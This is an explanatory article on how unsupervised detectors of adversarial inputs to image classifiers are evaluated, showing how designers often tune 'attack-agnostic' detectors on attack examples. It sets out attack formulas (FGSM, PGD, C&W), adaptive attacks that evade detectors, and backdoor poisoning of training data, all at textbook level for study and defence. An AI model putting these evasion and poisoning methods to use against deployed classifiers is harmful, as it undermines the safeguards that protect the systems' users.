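# Evaluation flaws in unsupervised detectors of adversarial inputs

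## What is an unsupervised detector of adversarial inputs?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. A detector of adversarial inputs works alongside the classifier and tries to flag such inputs before anyone relies on the label. Designers build an unsupervised detector without examples of attacks, using only a model of normal inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Many papers that propose an unsupervised detector present it as needing no knowledge of the attack. This can be misleading, because designers sometimes tune the detector's settings on attack examples, and some detectors work only if the attacker stays within limits that nobody enforces.

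### How attackers alter an image

An image classifier is usually a neural network, in which layers of simple units called neurons turn pixel values into one score per class. These scores are called logits, and the classifier gives the image the label of the class with the highest logit. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) call an altered image x′ an adversarial example for a clean image x if x′ is close to x and the classifier gives the two images different labels. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the classifier should give.

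Researchers mostly use one of three norms to measure how close an adversarial input is to the original. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels each change a little. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an experiment allows in the chosen norm. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) tests its detector at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. In L∞, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, change by at most 8.

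Changes this small can flip a label because their effects add up. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) illustrate this with a sum of n input values, each multiplied by a weight. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The same ε therefore has a larger effect on the sum in a larger image, because n is larger. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values.

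Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this idea to a whole network by moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss L for the true label y: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)). With ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, FGSM made a simple classifier mislabel 99.9% of the altered images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the update

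xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))]

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest image within the budget. For an L∞ budget this just means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack starts from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker can restart it many times. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The basic iterative method (BIM), which also appears in many evaluations, is the same procedure without the random start.

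FGSM and PGD spend a fixed budget. The attack that Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), usually shortened to C&W, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. In its L2 form it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

where Zᵢ is the logit of class i. The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second measures how far the strongest rival class is ahead of the target. The constant c sets the balance between them: if it is too small the label never changes, and if it is too large the image drifts further than it needs to. The attacker finds a good value by binary search.

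The setting κ controls confidence. With κ = 0, the loss ℓ stops decreasing once the target class's logit equals the highest of the others, so the image ends up only just across the boundary. With κ = 20, the attack continues until the target's logit is 20 above the next highest. This usually requires a larger change to the image, but the result is more likely to fool other classifiers too. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) lists the high-confidence version as an attack that researchers use specifically against detectors. DeepFool, another common test, resembles C&W at κ = 0. It repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and takes the shortest step across the nearest class boundary.

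### From an image to a flag

By 2017, researchers had proposed many defences meant to classify adversarial examples correctly. Carlini and Wagner report that most of these had failed and that researchers had turned to detecting adversarial inputs instead. A detector computes features of the input, reduces them to a single score and compares the score with a threshold. If the score falls on the wrong side, the system rejects the input. Otherwise, it keeps the classifier's label.

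One example is I-defender, which Zheng and Hong (2018) describe in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties of Deep Neural Networks*. They take a trained classifier, leave it unchanged, and run all of its training images through it. For each image, they record the outputs of the hidden neurons (those between the pixels and the logits) in the fully connected layers. These outputs form a list of numbers h, the image's hidden state. They leave out the convolutional layers because the outputs of those layers depend on position in the image and are harder to model.

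For each class they then fit a Gaussian mixture to the hidden states of that class's images:

p(h | class) = w₁·N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_K·N(h; μ_K, Σ_K)

Each of the K components is a Gaussian with its own centre μ, spread Σ and weight w. Together they describe where the hidden states of a class, such as natural automobile images, usually fall. Each class also has a threshold. When the classifier labels a new image "automobile", the detector computes p(h | automobile) and rejects the image if it is below the automobile threshold.

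Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a bird until the classifier calls it an automobile. Zheng and Hong's method relies on the hypothesis that the picture's hidden state will be quite unlike that of a real automobile, so the automobile mixture should assign it low probability. They model hidden states instead of images because hidden states have far fewer dimensions.

A designer needs only clean inputs to set the threshold. Suppose the designer has 10,000 of them and accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that the detector may wrongly flag 5% of clean inputs. The designer sorts the 10,000 scores and places the threshold so that the 500 most suspicious lie beyond it. Zheng and Hong similarly set thresholds for two versions of their detector, ID-95 and ID-99, to keep 95% and 99% of the natural training images. This procedure doesn't measure how well a detector catches attacks. A detector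 that flagged 5% of inputs at random would also flag about 500 of the 10,000 clean inputs, but it would catch only about 5% of adversarial examples.

### Measuring a detector

The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only examples that fool the classifier, which is sensible because an altered image that still gets its correct label does no harm. The detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of clean images that the detector flags. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Both had been trained on attack examples, and catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of clean images. Even so, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, complain that Carlini and Wagner do not report false-positive rates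 consistently for the detectors they examine.

Adjusting the threshold to catch more adversarial inputs also flags more clean ones. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 (or 50 on a percentage scale) is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It lets people compare detectors without choosing a threshold, but it averages over thresholds that no one would use. An operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1% cares only about the far left edge of the curve.

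### Why leave attacks out of the training data?

The obvious way to build a detector is to show it attacks. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to a middle layer of a classifier and trained it to tell clean images from adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10 it was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. This is supervised detection, and its weakness is attacks that were not in the training set. Zheng and Hong compare I-defender with published results for this kind of subnetwork, trained on one strong iterative L∞ attack:

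| Attack on CIFAR-10 (classifier accuracy under attack) | Supervised subnetwork | I-defender (ID-95) |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative L∞ (13.1%), the subnetwork's training attack | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Iterative L2 (10.8%) | 98.7 | 79.4 |
| FGSM (27.8%) | 69.0 | 87.5 |
| DeepFool (24.5%) | 49.3 | 87.6 |
| Iterative L∞, weaker (29.6%) | 49.3 | 78.7 |
| FGSM, weaker (45.7%) | 49.3 | 85.0 |

On its own attack, the subnetwork easily outperforms I-defender, but it drops to chance on a weaker version of that attack. I-defender never matches the subnetwork's best result, but its results vary much less.

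Zheng and Hong label these figures AUC, but AUC does not depend on a threshold, and ID-95 and ID-99 differ only in their thresholds. The figures look more like accuracies on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. If so, they also hint that a false-positive rate set on one collection of clean images may not hold on another. ID-99 flags fewer inputs of every kind, yet it scores about three points higher than ID-95 on the stronger FGSM attack. That can happen only if ID-95 flagged at least six percentage points more of the clean test images than ID-99 did, whereas the training images would suggest a gap of four.

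The evidence against supervised detectors is more mixed than the table suggests. The table shows the subnetwork performing at chance on DeepFool, but Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on iterative attacks transferred to it relatively well. The difference is probably due to attack strength. They used the smallest ε that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and they report that a detector trained at a large ε does poorly at a small one, while the reverse works reasonably well. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a supervised detector trained only on FGSM averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks, but its macro-F1 score (a measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms) fell to 84% on TIPIM, a different kind of attack.

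A supervised detector may generalise well to attacks similar to those it was trained on, but its designer cannot know whether the next attack will be similar. The main appeal of the unsupervised approach is that a model of clean inputs does not depend on any particular attack, at least in principle. *NeuroTrace* (2026), a detection paper, still lists poor generalisation to unseen attacks as a drawback of supervised methods.

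### What the attacker knows about the detector

Everything in the table above comes from attackers who ignored the detector. A statement of what the attacker knows, wants and is able to change is a threat model, and for detectors the first of these matters most. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks the classifier alone. The result is a static attack.
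- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters, and can design an attack to fool the classifier and the detector together. An attack designed against one particular defence in this way is an adaptive attack.

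All of this is separate from what the attacker knows about the classifier, so a zero-knowledge attacker in this sense may still know all of the classifier's weights.

Carlini and Wagner treat the static attack as the minimum test, since a detector that fails it will also fail the harder ones. The limited-knowledge test is informative only when the static attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds. In this test, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, makes adversarial examples for it, and uses them against the original target. This can work because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

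Zheng and Hong tested I-defender by training two copies of the classifier and detector independently on the same data. They then attacked the first copy, using its parameters and an objective that penalized being detected. Under an iterative L∞ attack, the detector's AUC fell to about 59 on the first copy, not far above guessing, but stayed at about 83 on the second. Under single-step FGSM, the AUCs were 93 and 94, so knowing the parameters gave the weaker attack almost no advantage. Zheng and Hong conclude that their approach withstands attackers who lack the parameters, which they consider sufficient for most applications. The results also show that much of the protection against the iterative attack depends on keeping the parameters secret.

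### Three claims in "needs no attack knowledge"

Zheng and Hong say I-defender detects adversarial inputs "without any knowledge of attackers". Phrases like this conflate three claims, and one can be true of a detector without the others being true.

In the narrowest sense, a detector is unsupervised if its training data contain no attacks. I-defender qualifies because its mixtures are fitted only to natural images. Setting the threshold on clean data isn't enough to make a detector unsupervised in this sense. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its detector's threshold on clean images, at a 2% target, but uses adversarial examples to identify the features the detector uses.

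A stronger claim is that the designers also used no attacks when choosing hyperparameters, which are settings such as which layers to read. Mizrahi and colleagues chose layers by how well each one separates clean images of different classes, which requires no attacks. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) present a detector that uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, to compare each image with ten text prompts, such as "An image with noise". They fit it on 200 clean images and call it zero-shot, but they chose the prompts by validation performance and chose the rule for combining them on a validation set that included several kinds of attack. Miller and colleagues hold that a method tuned on labelled attacks is "actually supervised". It is unclear whether the stronger claim holds for I-defender,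 because Zheng and Hong do not explain how they chose K, the number of mixture components.

The broadest claim is that the detector relies on no assumptions about how attackers behave. No amount of clean training data can guarantee that. I-defender was trained without examples of attacks, and its AUC was 59 against an attacker who had seen the detector. Miller and colleagues describe ADA, an unsupervised detector, as making no strong assumptions about the attacker, only that the perturbation is small enough to escape notice by people or machines. That is still an assumption about the attacker, and an attacker who doesn't mind a visible change can violate it.

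## Which settings of these detectors are chosen with knowledge of the attack?

Fitting a detector to clean images does not determine all of its settings. For example, a designer who fits Gaussians to a classifier's hidden layers still has to choose which layers to use and how much weight to give each one. Machine-learning researchers usually choose such settings by trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on a labelled validation set. Miller and colleagues point out that this is a problem for an unsupervised detector, because a validation set of only clean images lets the designer measure false alarms but not the detection rate, which is what they would want to maximise.

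If the validation set includes labelled attack images, the designer can pick the settings that catch the attack, but the attack is then no longer unknown. Miller and colleagues therefore call such a method supervised, even if everything else in it comes from clean images. As with other supervised detectors, its detection rate for a new attack could be much lower than the published one. Miller and colleagues also ask researchers to state separately what the defender and the attacker know, so that readers can check for hidden assumptions.

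A supervised network learns thousands of weights from attack images, whereas a designer who uses them to pick the best of eight layers extracts at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3). Calling both methods supervised may seem too harsh, since it hides this large difference in degree. But sometimes a single bit determines almost all of a detector's performance, as it did for one score that Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) tested on CIFAR-10 in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*.

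Ma and colleagues computed a score called Bayesian uncertainty by running the classifier 50 times on the same image, with a random half of its units switched off each time, and measuring how much the outputs varied. They trained a detector on this score using a single-step attack like FGSM. It worked fairly well on several other attacks, but its AUC was 2.65% on a version of BIM that always takes 50 steps. An AUC so far below 50% means the score separated attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. The 50 steps had probably pushed the images so far past the class boundary that the classifier's outputs varied less on them than on clean images. When they trained the detector on this attack instead, its AUC was 97.3%, almost exactly what reversing the first detector would have given.

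In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) found the same reversal in a detector that combined two other scores. The detector's AUC on BIM was 96.8% when they trained it on BIM and 3.1% when they trained it on FGSM.

### What a designer can set from clean images

| Setting | What clean images are enough to measure | What also takes attack images |
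|---|---|---|
| Layers to read | How well each layer separates the clean classes | Which layers an attack disturbs |
| Weight of each layer | How widely each layer's scores vary on clean images | Which layers best separate clean from attacked images |
| Kernel bandwidth | Which bandwidth best fits held-out clean images | Which bandwidth best exposes attacks |
| Number of neighbours | Whether the estimate is stable | Which number gives the best detection rate |
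| Softmax temperature | How well the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy | Which temperature makes attacked images stand out |
| Input noise | How noise changes clean scores | Whether it changes attacked scores differently |
| Autoencoder architecture | How accurately the autoencoder reproduces clean images | Whether it reproduces the attacker's changes too |
| Direction of the score | The range of clean scores | The side of that range on which attacks fall |
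| Threshold | The false-positive rate | The detection rate |

Clean images fully determine only the threshold, once the designer has decided how many false alarms are acceptable. Most other settings can be chosen by some sensible criterion that uses only clean images, but the best value by that criterion may not be the best for detection.

Kernel density, a score that several detectors use, shows how much a setting can matter. It measures how close an image's features are to those of the training images in its predicted class:

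KD(x) = average over those training images xᵢ of exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / σ²)

The bandwidth σ determines how far away a neighbour can be and still contribute. Ma and colleagues chose the σ that gave the best detection AUC, which was 3.79 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The MNIST value is almost fifteen times the CIFAR-10 value, so a designer cannot safely reuse one data set's σ on another.

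The right direction is also hard to guess for kernel density. Attacked images would be expected to have a lower likelihood than clean ones, but Miller and colleagues report, from Carlini and Wagner's experiments on CIFAR-10, that 80% of images attacked with C&W had a higher likelihood than the originals. A designer who doesn't want to assume a direction can flag both unusually high and unusually low scores, but the two sides must then share the allowed false-positive rate. If the total is 5%, each side might get 2.5%, and the detector will miss some attacks that a one-sided threshold would have caught.

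### OpenMax and MagNet

OpenMax measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of a class. It then uses a Weibull distribution, which is often fitted to extreme values, to judge whether that distance is unusual for an unattacked image. Miller and colleagues report that two of OpenMax's hyperparameters require attack examples, because its designers' method sets them to maximise performance on labelled attacks.

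The paper that introduced the ADA detector compared it with OpenMax on CIFAR-10, using the code released by OpenMax's designers. It used 137 attacked images to set OpenMax's two hyperparameters for the FGSM test and 152 for the C&W test. For CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, it used 150. OpenMax was therefore tuned separately for each attack it was then tested on, although with few images compared with the 9,243 successful FGSM images and 9,920 successful C&W images generated from the CIFAR-10 test set.

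Even when tuned on labelled attacks, OpenMax did worst of the three detectors on FGSM, and ADA, which used no labelled attacks to set its hyperparameters, easily beat it on C&W. So tuning on attacks doesn't guarantee a good detector. ADA's designers ran the comparison and had an interest in the result, although they gave OpenMax an advantage by letting it use labelled attacks.

MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) is harder to classify. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reproduce it. They are trained only on clean images, so they should reproduce clean images better than attacked ones. One MagNet score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − AE(x)‖, where AE(x) is the autoencoder's output. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey, describes the threshold for this score as coming from a validation set. The other score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much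 the classifier's output probabilities for the image differ from those for the reconstruction. According to *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018), MagNet rejects an image if this divergence exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original.

The divergence depends on a softmax temperature, T. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

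probability of class i = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

With T = 1, a confident classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class, so its outputs for two somewhat different images can look almost identical. A higher T spreads the probability out and makes differences among the other classes visible. If T is too high, every output is nearly uniform and the differences vanish again.

Meng and Chen say that MagNet learns to detect adversarial examples without any examples of them or knowledge of how attackers make them. They also argue that defences in general should be independent of the attack. The autoencoder's training is consistent with this. But Miller and colleagues object that MagNet has several hyperparameters, including the temperatures and the autoencoder architecture, and that the architecture had to differ between MNIST and CIFAR-10. These have to be chosen somehow, and picking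 the autoencoder that best reproduces clean images is not obviously right, because a very accurate one may reproduce the attacker's changes too, leaving no error to detect.

Miller and colleagues argue that these choices are extremely hard to make well without looking at attacks, but they do not show that Meng and Chen looked at any. Their argument is a reason to ask how Meng and Chen made the choices. It does not establish that MagNet's claim is false.

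### The Mahalanobis detector

The detector that Lee and colleagues proposed begins entirely with clean data. They run the training images through a trained classifier and record each image's features f(x) at some layer. They then compute the mean μ_c of each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how features vary around their class means. The score of a new image is

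M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Mahalanobis distance is like ordinary distance, except that deviations count less in directions where clean features vary a lot. A more negative score means a more unusual image.

Lee and colleagues then nudge each image in the direction that raises its score, x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓM(x)), and score the result, because they found that this can separate normal images from abnormal ones more clearly. The defender picks the noise size ε, which is unrelated to the attacker's budget. Lee and colleagues also compute a score M_ℓ at the end of each block of layers and combine the scores into a weighted sum, Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x).

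In their experiments on adversarial examples, Lee and colleagues used adversarial images to choose both the noise size ε and the weights α_ℓ. They took 10% of the test images (1,000 for CIFAR-10) and built from them a training set of clean, adversarial and randomly noised images. On this set, they fitted the weights by logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum that best separates two labelled groups. They chose ε from eleven candidates between 0 and 0.2 by cross-validation, which repeatedly tunes on one part of the set and checks on another. The remaining 90% of the test images were used to evaluate the detector.

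In their main results, they tuned the detector separately for FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and C&W. The four figures they report for each classifier therefore come from four versions of the detector, each tuned for the attack it was tested on. They also report results for a version tuned on FGSM alone.

The additions matter a great deal, at least on a related task that Lee and colleagues studied, which was spotting images from outside the classifier's training data. They showed SVHN photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier and set the threshold to flag 5% of CIFAR-10 images:

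| Version of the detector | SVHN images flagged |
|---|---|
| Last layer only, no added noise | 54.5% |
| Last layer only, with added noise | 92.3% |
| Several layers, no added noise | 91.5% |
| Several layers, with added noise | 96.4% |

Some of this improvement probably comes from reading more layers, which would help even with equal weights. A second comparison isolates the effect of tuning. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the full detector flagged 91.9% of SVHN photographs when Lee and colleagues tuned it on SVHN photographs, but only 41.9% when they tuned it on FGSM images. They computed the class means and the covariance the same way in both cases, but used different data to set ε and the weights.

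Lee and colleagues write in their introduction that they can tune the hyperparameters "only using in-distribution (training) samples", meaning images like those on which the classifier was trained. In the experiments, they used clean images and FGSM versions of the same images. The description is fair for the task of detecting out-of-distribution images, since the tuning used none, but a hasty reader could wrongly conclude that tuning the detector for adversarial examples requires no attacks.

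Lee and colleagues also criticise ODIN, an earlier method for spotting outside images, for reasons similar to Miller and colleagues'. ODIN's designers tuned its temperature and noise size on examples of outside images, but Lee and colleagues object that a defender often has no such examples in advance.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The main detector that Ma and colleagues propose uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data seem to have around a given point. In a flat sheet of evenly scattered points, doubling the radius of a circle around one of them takes in about four times as many neighbours. In three-dimensional space, doubling the radius of a sphere takes in about eight times as many. The detector works out the dimension from the distances to the k nearest clean images:

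LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σᵢ log( rᵢ(x) / r_k(x) ) ]⁻¹

where rᵢ(x) is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs from 1 to k. Suppose the neighbours are evenly spread in m dimensions. The i-th neighbour then lies at about (i/k)^(1/m) times the distance of the k-th. The average of log(i/k) approaches −1 as k grows, so the average in the formula approaches −1/m, and the estimate comes out near m.

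Clean images occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and Ma and colleagues treat that part as a surface of fairly low dimension. An attacker can change every pixel, so an adversarial example probably lies slightly off this surface, with neighbours from more than one part of it. Its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) should therefore be higher than a clean image's. In their illustration, an adversarial point and a normal point have the same kernel density, but the adversarial point has an LID of about 4.4 and the normal point about 1.5.

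The detector computes an LID at every layer of the classifier (26 for CIFAR-10) by comparing the image with a batch of 100 clean ones. The neighbours are all clean images, but the detector learns how to weight the layers by fitting a logistic regression to labelled clean, noisy and adversarial images. Ma and colleagues also used attacks to choose k, the number of neighbours. They took the value with the highest detection AUC averaged over all five attacks they studied, which was 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN.

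Ma and colleagues kept the test images out of training, which guards against a detector that has merely memorised particular images. The attacks were still familiar, because the same five produced both the training and the test examples. Ma and colleagues also trained a detector on a single attack and tested it on the other four, but they do not mention choosing k again for that experiment. If they kept the same k, they had already used the four supposedly unseen attacks to choose it.

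Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues hide this, and readers of either paper can see that its main results concern known attacks. Ma and colleagues present their detector as a proof of concept, say their main goal is to characterise adversarial examples rather than to offer a pure defence, and leave attacks at other confidence levels to future work. Miller and colleagues' argument is stronger against a method whose designers tuned it on attacks without saying so, because readers will then take its results as evidence about unknown attacks.

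In their review, Aldahdooh and colleagues call a detector unsupervised only if the defender uses nothing but clean data both to train it and to design it. They class kernel density, LID and the Mahalanobis detector as supervised, and MagNet and I-defender as unsupervised. A reviewer can usually check the training by reading how the method works, but checking the design would require a record of everything the designers tried.

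### Attacks in training, under an unsupervised label

A method can also be called "unsupervised" when its training data openly include attacks. In *Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model*, Chyou, Su and Hsu (2023) train the classifier itself to keep the logits of all the incorrect classes close to a common value, which makes these logits hard for an attacker to move. The attacker can still lower the logit of the correct class, but then no logit is as high as it should be. Their detector flags an image if its highest logit is below one threshold or its lowest logit is below another.

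During training, they attack 10% of the images in each batch with a short version of PGD that pushes down the correct logit. They compared the result with a version trained without attacks:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 (budget 8/255) | Detection rate without attacks in training | Detection rate with attacks in training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 23.5% | 94.2% |
| DeepFool | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks | 99% | 100% |
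| False-positive rate | 0% | 2.5% |

The false-positive rates differ, so a looser threshold might have recovered some of the lost detections in the version trained without attacks. Even so, much of the detector's success against PGD and DeepFool appears to come from the attacks used in training.

Chyou and colleagues give several reasons for calling their method unsupervised. The classifier doesn't learn the attacks directly, because only the incorrect logits of the attacked images enter the training objective. The training attack is a different type from the standard attacks in their tests, and it is weaker, using five steps where most papers use ten. Finally, the method caught every white-box attack they tried (in which the attacker knows the classifier completely), whereas supervised detectors, they say, cannot handle unknown attacks.

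The point about the training objective is a good one, because nobody trains this detector to tell attacked images from clean ones, and its thresholds come from the logits of clean images. In this respect it is closer to an adversarially trained classifier, which is trained on attacked images to make it more robust, than to the supervised subnetwork of Metzen and colleagues.

The success against many attacks is a weaker argument, since a supervised detector that generalised well would still be supervised. Some of the test attacks were also similar to the training attack. FGSM, BIM and PGD are closely related, and some tests used the same budget as the training. The lowest detection rate in the main comparison, 78.8%, was for DeepFool with no limit on the size of the change. Chyou and colleagues write that unsupervised methods must work "with only the original training data", and theirs doesn't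 meet that description. It would be more accurate to say they trained it without attack labels.

Their thresholds have a separate problem that does not involve attacks. They set both thresholds using CIFAR-10 test images, excluding those that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. They explain that the highest logit of such an image is often low enough to trigger the detector. The classifier's accuracy is around 86%, so this removes about one clean image in seven, including many that the detector would have flagged. An operator who cannot leave those images out should expect a false-positive rate above 2.5%.

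### A setting that describes the attack itself

Some settings encode a fact about the attack even if the designer never looks at an example of it. Data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the classifier's training data instead of its inputs, provides a clear case. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark to some training images and labels them with a chosen class, so the classifier later assigns that class to any image with the mark.

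The spectral-signature method is a filter for such images. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the filter takes the features of all training images with a given label, finds the direction in which they vary most, and removes images according to their position along that direction. It needs no labelled examples of poisoned images, but its threshold depends on a bound on how many images the attacker has poisoned, which a defender is unlikely to know. The filter's designers used test-set accuracy as a guide to this number, but Miller and colleagues reply that the attacker may have poisoned the test set too.

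They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 poisoned images, each with one pixel slightly changed. They set the threshold so that the filter would remove half of the clean images, without assuming that the defender knew how many images were poisoned. The filter caught between 44% and 67% of the poisoned images, depending on the size of the change. Removing half of all images at random would have caught about 50%. The filter did well on the more visible backdoors for which its designers had reported results, so this test shows only that it fails on some attacks.

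### Designs that nobody reports

The influence of attacks is hardest to see when designers use them to decide which ideas to abandon. Miller and colleagues describe a case in which the designers disclosed this. Feinman and colleagues built a kernel-density detector from clean images, found that it did not perform very well without supervision, and proposed a supervised version. Suppose they had instead tried other ways of modelling clean images until one did well against the same attacks, and published only that one. The detector would have contained no attack images and its description would have met the usual definition of an unsupervised method, even though they had used the attacks to choose it.

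Keeping separate test images doesn't prevent this. A large test set makes it less likely that a design scores best by luck on a few images, but if every image comes from the same two or three attacks, the top-scoring design may just be the one best suited to those attacks.

The same objection applies to the critics. *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) introduces ADA as "purely unsupervised". In their later review, Miller and colleagues list the improvements that led from a baseline to the "best-performing" version, such as a better model of the features, the use of several layers, and information about which classes the classifier tends to confuse. They had reasons unrelated to attacks for some of these. For instance, they chose log-normal distributions because the outputs of the units they model are never negative. But finding the version that best detects attacks requires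 comparing versions on some attacks. If those comparisons influenced the final design, ADA also depends partly on the attacks used to test it.

The same review has a second, more explicit example. In their backdoor experiments, Miller and colleagues compared the spectral-signature filter with their own method, which groups each class's training images into clusters, blurs every image, and measures what share of each cluster changes label. This share should be high in poisoned clusters because blurring weakens the attacker's mark. For one size of pixel change, they plotted the shares for all 18 clusters, saw a wide gap between the single poisoned cluster and the rest, and set the threshold at 0.1 for all their experiments. With this threshold, the method caught at least 96% of the poisoned images and removed no more than 0.4% of the clean ones.

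The gap was wide enough that many other thresholds would probably have worked as well, and they report similar plots for the other sizes. But they chose the threshold after looking at data they knew was poisoned. A defender with clean training data would have seen no such gap and needed another way to choose the threshold.

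## Can the settings be chosen from clean data alone?

Clean images are enough to set a detector's threshold, but its detection rate also depends on how attacks shift the scores, which clean images can't show. Some designers have tried to avoid this problem by replacing tuned settings with fixed rules. Their detectors can work well, but every fixed rule detects some attacks better than others.

### Why the best detector depends on the attack

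Suppose a designer can compute two scores, A and B, perhaps from two layers of a classifier. On clean images the scores are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The designer is choosing between a detector that uses only A, one that uses only B, and one that uses (A + B)/√2, where dividing by √2 brings the standard deviation of the sum back to 1. Each detector has a false-positive rate of 5% if it flags anything above 1.645.

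Suppose an attack adds 3 to A and leaves B alone. Attacked images then have an average A of 3, and the detector that reads A catches about 91% of them. The equally weighted score rises by 3/√2, or about 2.12, and its detector catches 68%. The detector that reads B catches 5%, no better than flagging images at random. Yet all three scores have the same distribution on clean images, so the designer cannot use clean scores to rank the detectors, however many clean images there are.

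Other attacks change the ranking. The last row of this table shows a fourth detector, which flags images whose pair of scores is far from (0, 0) in any direction. Every detector has a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | Attack adds 3 to A | Attack adds 3 to B | Attack adds 3 to both | Attack subtracts 3 from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 91% | 5% | 91% | almost 0% |
| A and B equally | 68% | 68% | over 99% | almost 0% |
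| B only | 5% | 91% | 91% | 5% |
| Distance from (0, 0) | 77% | 77% | 97% | 77% |

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, explains the pattern. Of all tests with a given false-positive rate, the one with the highest detection rate flags the inputs for which this ratio is largest:

p(x | attacked) / p(x | clean)

A designer can estimate only the denominator from clean data. In the example, an attack that adds 3 to A makes the ratio exp(3A − 4.5), which rises with A and does not involve B, so the best detector uses only A. The best detector for an attack that adds 3 to B uses only B, so no single detector can be the best against both attacks.

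The distance detector is a sensible choice when the attack's direction is unknown, and it is the best possible test against an attack that shifts the scores by 3 in a random direction. But it catches only 77% of these attacks, while a detector designed for a known direction would catch 91%, and the gap widens as the number of scores grows. With 26 independent scores, as many as the LID detector computes on CIFAR-10, a distance detector would catch only about 31% of attacks that shift one score by 3. Designers are therefore tempted to weight the layers, and they want attack images to set the weights.

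### Fixed rules in place of fitted weights

The LID and Mahalanobis detectors learn their layer weights from attack images. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes JTLA, a detector that instead puts the layers' scores on a common scale and combines them with a standard formula.

At each layer, JTLA finds the k clean images whose features are closest to those of the new image and counts how many belong to each class. If the classifier has labelled the image "automobile", JTLA compares these counts with the usual ones for clean images that get that label:

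T = Σᵢ kᵢ · log( kᵢ / (k · πᵢ) )

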